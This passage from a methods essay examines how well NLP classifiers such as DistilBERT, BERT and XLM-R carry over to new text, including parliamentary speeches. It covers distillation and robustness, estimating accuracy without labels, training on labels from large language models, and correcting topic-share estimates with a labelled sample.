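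*How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) compares models with HANS scores further above the 50% floor. RoBERTa large scored 90.2% on MNLI and 78.2% on HANS, a loss of 12 points, while DistilRoBERTa scored 83.8% and 58.6%, a loss of 25. The distilled model's extra loss is therefore not just a result of scores bunching near 50%. But the comparison combines the effects of size, pretraining text and distillation. RoBERTa large has more than four times as many parameters as DistilRoBERTa, which was distilled from RoBERTa base and had less pretraining text than RoBERTa.

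### Why did DistilBERT do so well on the speeches?

In the manifesto study, Aßenmacher and colleagues found a slightly smaller drop for DistilBERT (12.0 points) than for BERT (13.6 points). This seems to conflict with the results on HANS.

DistilBERT's slight lead could easily be due to chance, since the order was reversed in Sauter's version. But chance can't explain the absence of a gap as large as the 8.6 points on HANS. If DistilBERT had been that far behind BERT on the speeches, its accuracy would have been about 47.5%, but it was 56.7%, with a standard error of 0.8 points.

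The main reason is probably that the tests differ in kind. HANS contains only pairs for which a common shortcut is useless, and the smaller model seems to rely on that shortcut more. The speeches were not chosen to make such shortcuts fail. The word "hospital" suggests welfare in a speech as well as in a manifesto, so a classifier that depends heavily on such words can still do fairly well.

Other tests on ordinary text also show a smaller difference between DistilBERT and BERT than HANS does. Hendrycks and colleagues trained DistilBERT on MNLI examples from telephone transcripts. It lost 1.9 points on letters, where BERT gained 0.9, and about 1.5 on face-to-face conversations, where BERT lost 0.7. DistilBERT's extra loss was 1 to 3 points, compared with 6.7 points between MNLI and HANS. On restaurant reviews, DistilBERT's average accuracy rose by 0.6 points when the cuisine changed, while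 BERT's fell by 0.8.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that distillation can make a model less robust, and cite DistilBERT's results on sentiment and reading. In the reading test, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points when it moved from CNN articles to the Daily Mail, and BERT lost 6.6. But in the other direction, DistilBERT gained 7.2 points and BERT 3.6. Each model lost an average of 1.5 points over the two directions.

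The Daily Mail's harder questions explain most of the difference between DistilBERT's drop and BERT's. When each model was trained and tested on the same outlet, DistilBERT scored 8.3 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN, and BERT scored 5.0 points lower. DistilBERT's main disadvantage in reading comprehension was its lower score on both outlets, 8 to 12 points below BERT's, whichever outlet the models were trained on.

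### Two distilled multilingual models

Distilled models can differ greatly from each other. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several small multilingual encoders on English and tested them in other languages. Two were distilled, multilingual DistilBERT from multilingual BERT and Multilingual MiniLM from XLM-R. The table also includes the small version of mmBERT, which was trained without a teacher. The table's last column gives the average over eight tasks and 26 languages, including English.

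| Model | Parameters (millions) | XNLI, English | XNLI, 14 other languages | Drop | Eight-task average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 135 | 79.0 | 57.9 | 21.1 | 57.7 |
| Multilingual MiniLM | 118 | 81.5 | 70.1 | 11.4 | 67.3 |
| mmBERT small | 141 | 85.7 | 72.8 | 12.9 | 70.0 |

The two distilled models were only 2.5 points apart in English, but Multilingual MiniLM led multilingual DistilBERT by 12 points in the other languages. Size does not explain this lead, because most of the parameters in both models store token vectors, and MiniLM has only about 22 million in its layers, compared with about 43 million for DistilBERT. A more likely reason is MiniLM's teacher, XLM-R, which was pretrained on far more text in most languages than DistilBERT's teacher, multilingual BERT. MiniLM also has twelve thin layers instead of six wide ones, which may have helped.

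Shtopko and colleagues did not test the two teachers, so their results don't show how much accuracy either model lost through distillation. They also used a single random seed and regard differences of about one point as noise. The gap between the distilled models is much larger than that on XNLI (10 points) and on the three question-answering tasks (16 to 18 points) in the 26 languages, but multilingual DistilBERT was slightly ahead at finding names.

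None of the eight tasks is topic classification, so the results are little evidence of how the two models would compare on manifestos. Aßenmacher and colleagues chose multilingual DistilBERT for their 38 languages, but they had labelled text in all of them. The model's weakness would probably matter more to someone with labelled text only in English.

### What can better distillation recover?

Ordinary distillation passes on the teacher's shortcuts along with its knowledge. If BERT is 95% sure of an answer only because the two sentences share many words, the student learns to be equally sure. Du and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the teacher sound less certain about easy examples:

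1. They measured how much each training example's error varied between five versions of BERT, pruned by different amounts. Examples with little variation counted as easy.
2. They gave each example a difficulty score, d, from 0.5 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest in MNLI.
3. They raised the teacher's probabilities to the power d and rescaled them to add up to one. For the easiest examples, probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1% become 76%, 16% and 8%.
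4. They trained the student on these softened probabilities as well as the correct labels.

MiniLM's accuracy on HANS rose from 51.4% to 57.8%, close to BERT's 59.8%, and its accuracy on MNLI rose slightly too. Ordinary distillation from the fine-tuned BERT reached only 53.7% on HANS.

Li and colleagues instead created extra training text by using a second model to rewrite 30% of the tokens in each example so that teacher and student would disagree as much as possible. They then trained the student to match the teacher on this text. Combined with a gradual change in the teacher's temperature, this raised DistilRoBERTa's accuracy on HANS from 58.6% to 68.6%, about halfway to RoBERTa large's 78.2%. On PAWS, accuracy rose only from 34.8% to 35.2%, while RoBERTa large scored 43.3%, so a method that reduces reliance on one shortcut may do little about another.

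Extra text can also target a genre missing from the original training data. Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, trained models on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and tested them on the more varied genres of MNLI. They had GPT-3 write about 48,000 sentence pairs from prompts describing four of those genres, such as a request for a sentence from a popular magazine article. BERT, already fine-tuned on SNLI, then gave each pair a probability for each category. The student, TinyBERT, has 4.4 million parameters and was trained to minimise the squared difference between its probabilities and BERT's. The table gives accuracy, where guessing would score about 33%.

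| Model | SNLI | MNLI, mostly targeted genres | MNLI, other genres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyBERT, fine-tuned | 78.3 | 54.2 | 55.5 |
| TinyBERT, ordinary distillation | 80.3 | 55.8 | 57.7 |
| TinyBERT, with the generated pairs | 80.5 | 57.2 | 59.9 |
| BERT (the teacher) | 90.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

The targeted pairs helped even with genres that GPT-3 wasn't told to imitate. But TinyBERT started almost 21 points behind BERT on the targeted genres, and ordinary distillation and the generated pairs together recovered only 3 of those points. Before distillation, TinyBERT dropped 24 points from SNLI to these genres, while BERT dropped 16. So a very small model can lose much more than BERT on ordinary new text too, although DistilBERT did not on the speeches.

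The teacher's probabilities were essential. GPT-3 had been asked to write each extra pair to fit a given label. When Stacey and Rei trained TinyBERT on those labels instead of the teacher's probabilities, its accuracy on the targeted genres fell to 45.6%, worse than with no extra pairs. GPT-3 is an old model, and a current one might write pairs that fit their labels more reliably.

Stacey and Rei also tried repeating the training examples that the student got wrong. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 65.9% on a difficult part of SNLI, where the wording of the second sentence gives fewer clues to the answer, but fell from 55.8% to 54.1% on the targeted MNLI genres. The generated pairs raised accuracy on the new genres but barely changed it on the difficult examples. Resistance to shortcuts and accuracy on a new genre can evidently improve separately, which supports the explanation for DistilBERT's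 contrasting results on HANS and the speeches.

The choice of pretrained model mattered more than the distillation method. When the student was another BERT model, using the generated pairs and a group of teachers raised accuracy on the targeted genres from 75.0% to 76.5%. DeBERTa, a newer encoder, scored 84.6% on the same genres after ordinary fine-tuning without distillation.

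## When can an existing classifier be reused?

Reusing a classifier is reasonable when a hand-labelled sample of the new text shows that it is accurate enough for the purpose. A few hundred labels give a rough estimate of accuracy, and methods that need no labels are less reliable. If accuracy is too low, new labels usually help more than unlabelled text, and a large language model can now supply many of them. Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce a false trend if its errors change over time, but researchers can use a labelled sample to correct for this.

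### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labelled data is to average the probabilities that a classifier gives to the labels it chooses. If this average is 0.85 on a set of speeches, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

The estimate is right only if the probabilities match how often the classifier is right. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), most classifiers don't meet this condition and many are overconfident. A classifier that labels 57% of the speeches correctly could easily give its predictions an average probability of 85%. Rescaling the probabilities on labelled source data reduces the mismatch on that data, but the same adjustment may be too small for the speeches.

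*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) describes a method that estimates accuracy from a confidence cutoff instead of average confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 70% of held-out manifesto statements correctly. The method finds the cutoff that the classifier's highest label probability exceeds for 70% of those statements, say 0.62. If the highest probability exceeds 0.62 for only 58% of speeches, the estimated accuracy on speeches is 58%. The cutoff accounts for overconfidence on manifestos, but the estimate will be too high if the classifier is more overconfident on speeches, because more of its mistakes will then exceed the cutoff.

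Another approach is to count how often pairs of classifiers agree, meaning that they give a text the same label. This can be done without knowing the correct labels. Models' accuracy on target data often has a straight-line relationship with their accuracy on source data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that where this line exists, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows almost the same line. One can therefore estimate the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy on target data.

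For example, suppose three classifiers agree as follows.

| Pair | Agreement on manifestos | Agreement on speeches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers 1 and 2 | 90% | 80% |
| Classifiers 1 and 3 | 80% | 68% |

After the probit transformation, the two manifesto figures become 1.28 and 0.84, and the two speech figures become 0.84 and 0.47. The line through these points has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −0.25. A classifier with 70% accuracy on manifestos has a probit of 0.52, so its predicted probit on speeches is 0.85 × 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.20, which corresponds to an accuracy of 58%. In practice, one would fit the line to many pairs of accuracies.

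Baek and colleagues tested the method mostly on images. On eight shifts where agreement followed a line, a refined version's estimates differed from the true accuracy by 1.5 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the cutoff method. On two shifts without a clear line, the differences were about 5 points for the refined version and 12 for the cutoff method. The main advantage of using agreement is that one can check whether the points form a line before trusting the estimate. The method appears to work only for neural networks, because agreement and accuracy followed different lines for logistic regression and other older types of model.

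Language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained parameters tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports that shuffling the training examples, or training on different subsets of them, left the models agreeing too often on target data. Giving each model different random starting weights in its added layer made the agreement line match the accuracy line much more closely. The next table gives the errors, as a percentage of the true accuracy, for models from several pretrained families on two shifts in natural language inference.

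| Method | New MNLI genres | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line fitted to agreement | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Agreement rate used directly as the estimate | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Average probability | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Cutoff | 12.0 | 6.3 |

On the new MNLI genres, the agreement line barely improved on simpler methods, partly because accuracy hardly fell. Its advantage was much larger for models that answer questions about passages, where its errors in estimating accuracy were between 2% and 7%, compared with 26% to 35% for the average probability. These comparisons included only shifts with a strong line. The paper also found the method unreliable for models that had not been fine-tuned, and it advises against relying on the method alone.

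None of these methods can detect a change in what the labels mean, because the classifiers' probabilities and their agreement with each other would stay the same while their accuracy fell. Similarly, if every classifier relies on the same shortcut, such as a publisher's house style, they will agree even when they are all wrong. Much of this research is also about images. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) still defines the problem as image classification under covariate shift.

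### Labelling a small sample

The dependable alternative is to label a random sample of the target text and count the classifier's mistakes. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 times the standard error and is widest when the true accuracy is 50%, as in the table.

| Labelled texts | Margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
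| 1,600 | ±2.5 points |

With 400 labels, the estimate misses the true accuracy by about 2 points on average. That is slightly worse than the agreement method did on images where its linear relationship held, but the error of the labelled estimate does not depend on the kind of shift. Labelling 400 speeches would take the New Zealand coder about five hours. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, or about 20 hours of coding.

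A rough estimate of accuracy is often enough. If a project needs 75% accuracy and the classifier gets 57% of 200 speeches right, the project doesn't need to label more. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) recommends 100 to 300 hand-labelled cases for choosing between models on a political coding task. A sample of that size could show that one model is far better than another, but would rarely distinguish two models that differ by a couple of percentage points.

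The sample has to be random. Choosing speeches that are easy to label, or only those from one famous debate, could make the classifier look better or worse than it is. The sample should also cover many debates and speakers, since errors tend to cluster within a debate.

A random sample gives only a rough estimate of how well a classifier performs on rare topics. If 5% of speeches are about defence, a sample of 400 will include about 20 on defence, and a recall of 0.6 measured on those has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Someone interested mainly in defence could label more of the speeches that the classifier assigns to that topic, plus a random sample of the rest. They would then have to weight each labelled speech by the number of speeches it represents.

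### Updating a classifier without new labels

If accuracy on the sample is too low, the easiest fixes leave the classifier itself unchanged. Choosing a new cutoff or correcting for a different mix of categories may be enough. If not, the classifier needs further training.

Agarwal and Nenkova tested two ways of updating an old model with unlabelled text from a later period. One was self-labelling:

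1. Fine-tune a model on the old labelled texts.
2. Use it to label texts from the later period.
3. Fine-tune a new model on the old texts with their human labels and the later texts with the first model's labels.

The other was further pretraining. When they continued pretraining on later text and then fine-tuned on the old labels, performance fell drastically, perhaps because there was too little text. They then tried fine-tuning on the old labels both before and after the extra pretraining.

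The table shows the average F1 gain over the oldest model for each kind of update and for training on human labels from the later period.

| Task | Model | New human labels | Self-labelling | Further pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names in tweets | BERT | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| | RoBERTa | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Negative reviews | BERT | 4.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| | RoBERTa | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
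| Newspaper sections | BERT | 9.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| | RoBERTa | 5.8 | 1.0 | −1.3 |

Self-labelling helped in all six rows, but on newspaper sections, the task where RoBERTa had deteriorated most, it raised the score by only 1.0 point, less than a fifth of the 5.8 points gained from new human labels. Further pretraining lowered the score on that task by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

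Self-labelling may help by teaching the model new words. An old classifier can label a sentence about vaccines as welfare because the sentence also mentions hospitals, and the new model can then learn that "vaccine" suggests welfare. But the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. If a word has changed its meaning, self-labelling will reinforce the old meaning.

For names, self-labelling appears to beat human labels, but the comparison is uneven because the self-labelled model learned from both the old tweets and the new ones, while the model with new human labels learned only from the new ones. Human labels for both periods still gave the best results. Agarwal and Nenkova also warn that they would have reached the wrong conclusion about further pretraining for names if they had tested only on tweets from 2019, where it seemed to work well.

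### Training a replacement on a large model's labels

Language models can now label new training data in place of people. In *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, to label training data for a much smaller classifier. The classifier was meant to sort speeches in *ParlaCAP*, a collection of 8 million speeches from 28 European parliaments, into "other" or one of the 21 policy topics of the Comparative Agendas Project, an international scheme for tracking political attention.

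GPT-4o labelled 34,800 speeches, 1,200 from each of 29 parliamentary collections, using a description of every topic. This cost about $100. The labelled speeches were then used to fine-tune a version of XLM-R large that had received further pretraining on 1.7 billion words of parliamentary proceedings. The resulting classifier had an F1 of 0.30 on public lands, a topic with only about a hundred training examples. A search for phrases such as "national park" and "forest fire" found more speeches, and GPT-4o assigned 779 of them to public lands. Adding these to the training data raised the F1 on that topic to 0.80.

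An expert labelled test speeches in four languages. The table gives macro-F1.

| Model | English | Croatian | Serbian | Bosnian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| ParlaCAP classifier | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Best older classifier for these topics | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The small classifier nearly matched GPT-4o, which agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. On about 400 Croatian speeches, Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) ranged from 0.59 to 0.68 between pairs of annotators and from 0.60 to 0.64 between GPT-4o and the annotators.

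The older classifiers also used XLM-R large, but they were trained on human-labelled texts from other collections. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues attribute ParlaCAP's lead of 5 to 9 points over them to its training on text like the test speeches. Judging by the models' names, one older classifier was trained on parliamentary speeches and another on party documents. Genre can't be the whole explanation, because the party-document classifier did at least as well as the parliamentary one in all four languages. ParlaCAP also had the advantage that GPT-4o and the human annotators worked from the same topic descriptions, so it could learn the project's own coding rules.

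The test scores probably also overstate how many speeches on rare topics GPT-4o and the classifier trained on its labels would find in a whole parliament. To get enough speeches on rare topics, the researchers drew 40 speeches from each category that GPT-4o had assigned. If GPT-4o mistook a speech on a rare topic for one on a common topic, that speech had little chance of entering the test set. The scores also cover only four of more than 20 languages.

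To reduce errors, the released data set labels a speech "mix" if the classifier's highest probability is below 0.60. In the tests, this removed 9% to 11% of the speeches, and accuracy on the rest was 69% to 76%. However, the remaining speeches are no longer a random sample. If speeches about one topic tend to be vaguer, more of them will be removed and that topic will look rarer than it is.

### Would a prompted model do better?

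If a large model can label the training data, it could also label everything and make the small classifier unnecessary. The same research group had compared the two approaches on English and South Slavic text in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025). For each task, they tested nine prompted models and a fine-tuned classifier. The tasks were judging the sentiment of parliamentary sentences, finding the topics of speeches and news articles, and identifying the genre of web pages. The prompts described the labels but gave no examples. The table shows average ranks among the ten models, where 1 is best.

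| Model | All 14 test sets | English | South Slavic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 3.2 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 (open-weight) | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Most of the prompted models matched or beat the fine-tuned classifier on sentiment, but the fine-tuned classifier beat most of them on topic and genre. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues suggest that large models already handle sentiment well because it is a broad notion, while topic and genre depend on a particular scheme's rules. The fine-tuned classifier may have done well on South Slavic genres partly because the researchers had removed difficult texts from the test sets. Both fine-tuned topic classifiers had also learned from a large model's labels, so the topic results don't compare prompting with training on human labels.

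The prompted models worked nearly as well in South Slavic languages as in English. On parliamentary text, their macro-F1 was 2 to 7 points lower for sentiment and 3 to 10 points lower for topic. These gaps are much smaller than many of those seen in zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, although the test sets may also differ in difficulty between languages.

Speed is the clearest reason to keep a small classifier. The fine-tuned model for parliamentary topics took 0.02 seconds per speech, most prompted models took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. The paper describes most prompted models as three to seven times slower, but its timings show a difference of 30 to 70 times. Processing 8 million speeches one at a time would take about two days with the small classifier and about 17 months with GPT-5. Running many requests at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the computing needed.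 Prompted models also occasionally give a label that is not on the list. The worst did so for 8% of news articles, and most others for less than 1%.

Researchers can prompt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, instead of commercial ones. Hilbig compared five open-weight models with four commercial ones on 34 political coding tasks. All five open-weight models ran on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average F1, 0.668, and the best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, had 0.648. On 9 of the 34 tasks, the best open-weight model did at least as well as the best commercial one. On simple tasks, the two groups' best models scored almost the same (0.735 and 0.740), but on tasks with many labels or several answers per text, the commercial models did better (0.605 versus 0.555).

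Eight of the nine models were best on at least one task, so an average ranking is a poor basis for choosing one. This is one reason Hilbig recommends testing candidates on labelled examples from the task itself. He did not test fine-tuned models, but notes that they may be cheaper and more reliable for large collections with a fixed set of labels.

Prompted models can themselves change, because a company may update a model without renaming it. If a researcher labels one year's speeches before such an update and the next year's after it, the apparent difference between the years may come from the model. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the researcher can keep the exact version. With a commercial model, the researcher can run some of the old speeches again and check whether the labels change.

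A prompted model's good score on a public data set may not carry over to new text. A large model's training data may have included the data set's texts and even their labels, and Hilbig could not rule this out for his tasks. Changes of topic and country can also lower a prompted model's accuracy, as they did for GPT-4o on genres and GPT-4 on hate speech. A prompted model therefore needs the same check on a labelled sample as a fine-tuned one.

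### How errors create false trends

Political scientists usually want to estimate how much attention a topic receives and how that varies over time or between parties. They rarely care about the label of any one speech. A classifier's accuracy does not show how its errors affect these estimates.

Suppose the true share of speeches about welfare is p, and the classifier has a recall of r and wrongly adds a proportion f of the other speeches (its false-positive rate). The share it reports is

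p × r + (1 − p) × f.

The table shows what happens when the true share stays at 20% but the classifier's recall falls, perhaps because politicians start to use new terms for benefits.

| Period | True share | Recall | False-positive rate | Reported share | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 20% | 0.8 | 5% | 20% | 92% |
| Later | 20% | 0.6 | 5% | 16% | 88% |

In the earlier period, the classifier misses welfare speeches that make up 4% of all speeches and wrongly labels another 4% as welfare, so the errors cancel out and the reported share is correct. In the later period, it misses 8% and still wrongly adds 4%. Attention to welfare therefore appears to fall by a fifth, although only the wording has changed. Accuracy falls by only four points, which many researchers would accept.

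Classifying more speeches would not correct the estimate. With 100,000 speeches from the later period, the usual margin of error around the reported 16% would be only about ±0.2 points, and the interval would exclude the true value. Correcting for label shift would lower the estimate further, to about 15%, because that method assumes that recall has not changed.

False trends matter most when the real effects are small. Osnabrügge and colleagues found that speech about political authority rose by about three percentage points after New Zealand's electoral reform. A rise of about three and a half percentage points in the classifier's false-positive rate could produce a similar result. There is no sign that this happened, but comparing the classifier's errors on labelled speeches from before and after the reform would test this directly.

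*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which regressions using labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Regression is the standard way to relate an outcome to traits such as a speaker's party.

### Correcting the estimate with labelled text

A random labelled sample of the target text shows how far the classifier's reported share is from the truth, and one can add the difference back:

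corrected share = reported share in all texts + average of (true label − predicted label) in the sample.

Each label is 1 if the text is about the topic and 0 if it isn't. In the later period above, a typical sample of 400 speeches would contain 80 about welfare. The classifier would find 48 of these and wrongly add 16 others, so it would report 64 speeches, or 16% of the sample, when the true share was 20%. Adding this 4-point difference to the 16% reported for all speeches gives 20%.

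This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that the resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that made the predictions. A biased classifier does not bias the corrected share, because the same bias appears in the sample and cancels out.

A better classifier makes the estimate more precise. With the 400 labels alone, an estimated share of 20% has a margin of ±3.9 points. Using the classifier as well reduces the margin to ±3.4. If the classifier had a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 2%, the margin would be ±1.9, which would take almost 1,800 labels to match without a classifier. A very poor classifier could make the margin wider than with the labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the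 predictions by a number λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. With a suitable λ, the estimate is never less precise than with the labels alone.

Replacing the classifier's labels with human ones wherever those exist can still leave the estimate biased, as *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out. If 400 of 10,000 speeches have human labels, replacing those 400 removes only 4% of the error, and the reported share rises from 16% to about 16.2%.

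Measuring a trend takes more labels than measuring a single share. With 400 labels from each period, the corrected change in the example is zero, with a margin of ±4.4 points. The correction removes the false decline, but a real decline of four points is still possible. Ruling that out would take perhaps 1,600 labels from each period, which would halve the margin.

Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, extends the correction to regressions and to samples in which some texts are more likely to be labelled than others. If π is the probability of choosing a text for hand-labelling, the value used in the analysis is

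predicted label + (true label − predicted label) / π

for a text with a human label, and the prediction alone for any other text. Suppose a researcher labels one in ten speeches by large parties and one in two by small parties. A mistake in a large party's speech then counts ten times, because it represents ten speeches, and one in a small party's speech counts twice. A regression on these values gives estimates that approach the correct ones as the sample grows, however biased the classifier is.

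The method was tested by estimating how common a category was in existing data sets of about 500 texts, using a language model's predictions and 100 human labels. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points for four of the data sets.

| Data set | Model's accuracy | Predictions alone | 100 labels alone | Predictions corrected with the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
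| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Power | 61% | 26.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The correction removed almost all of the bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. For misinformation, intervals based on the uncorrected predictions contained the true value less than 1% of the time, even though the model was 78% accurate. Where the model was poor, the corrected estimates were hardly better than estimates from the human labels alone. For emotion, the uncorrected predictions had the smallest typical error because the model's mistakes nearly cancelled out. But a researcher would need human labels to know that, and the uncorrected intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

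The correction works only if the human labels are right. If the coder tends to put borderline speeches under welfare, the corrected share will have the same bias. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) deals with this problem.

The labelled texts must also come from the collection under study, and every text in that collection must have had some chance of being chosen for labelling. Labelled manifestos can't be used to correct estimates for speeches, and a sample from 2025 can't be used to correct estimates for 2026. Someone who uses a classifier to follow parliamentary debates over time therefore needs to label a new sample every year.
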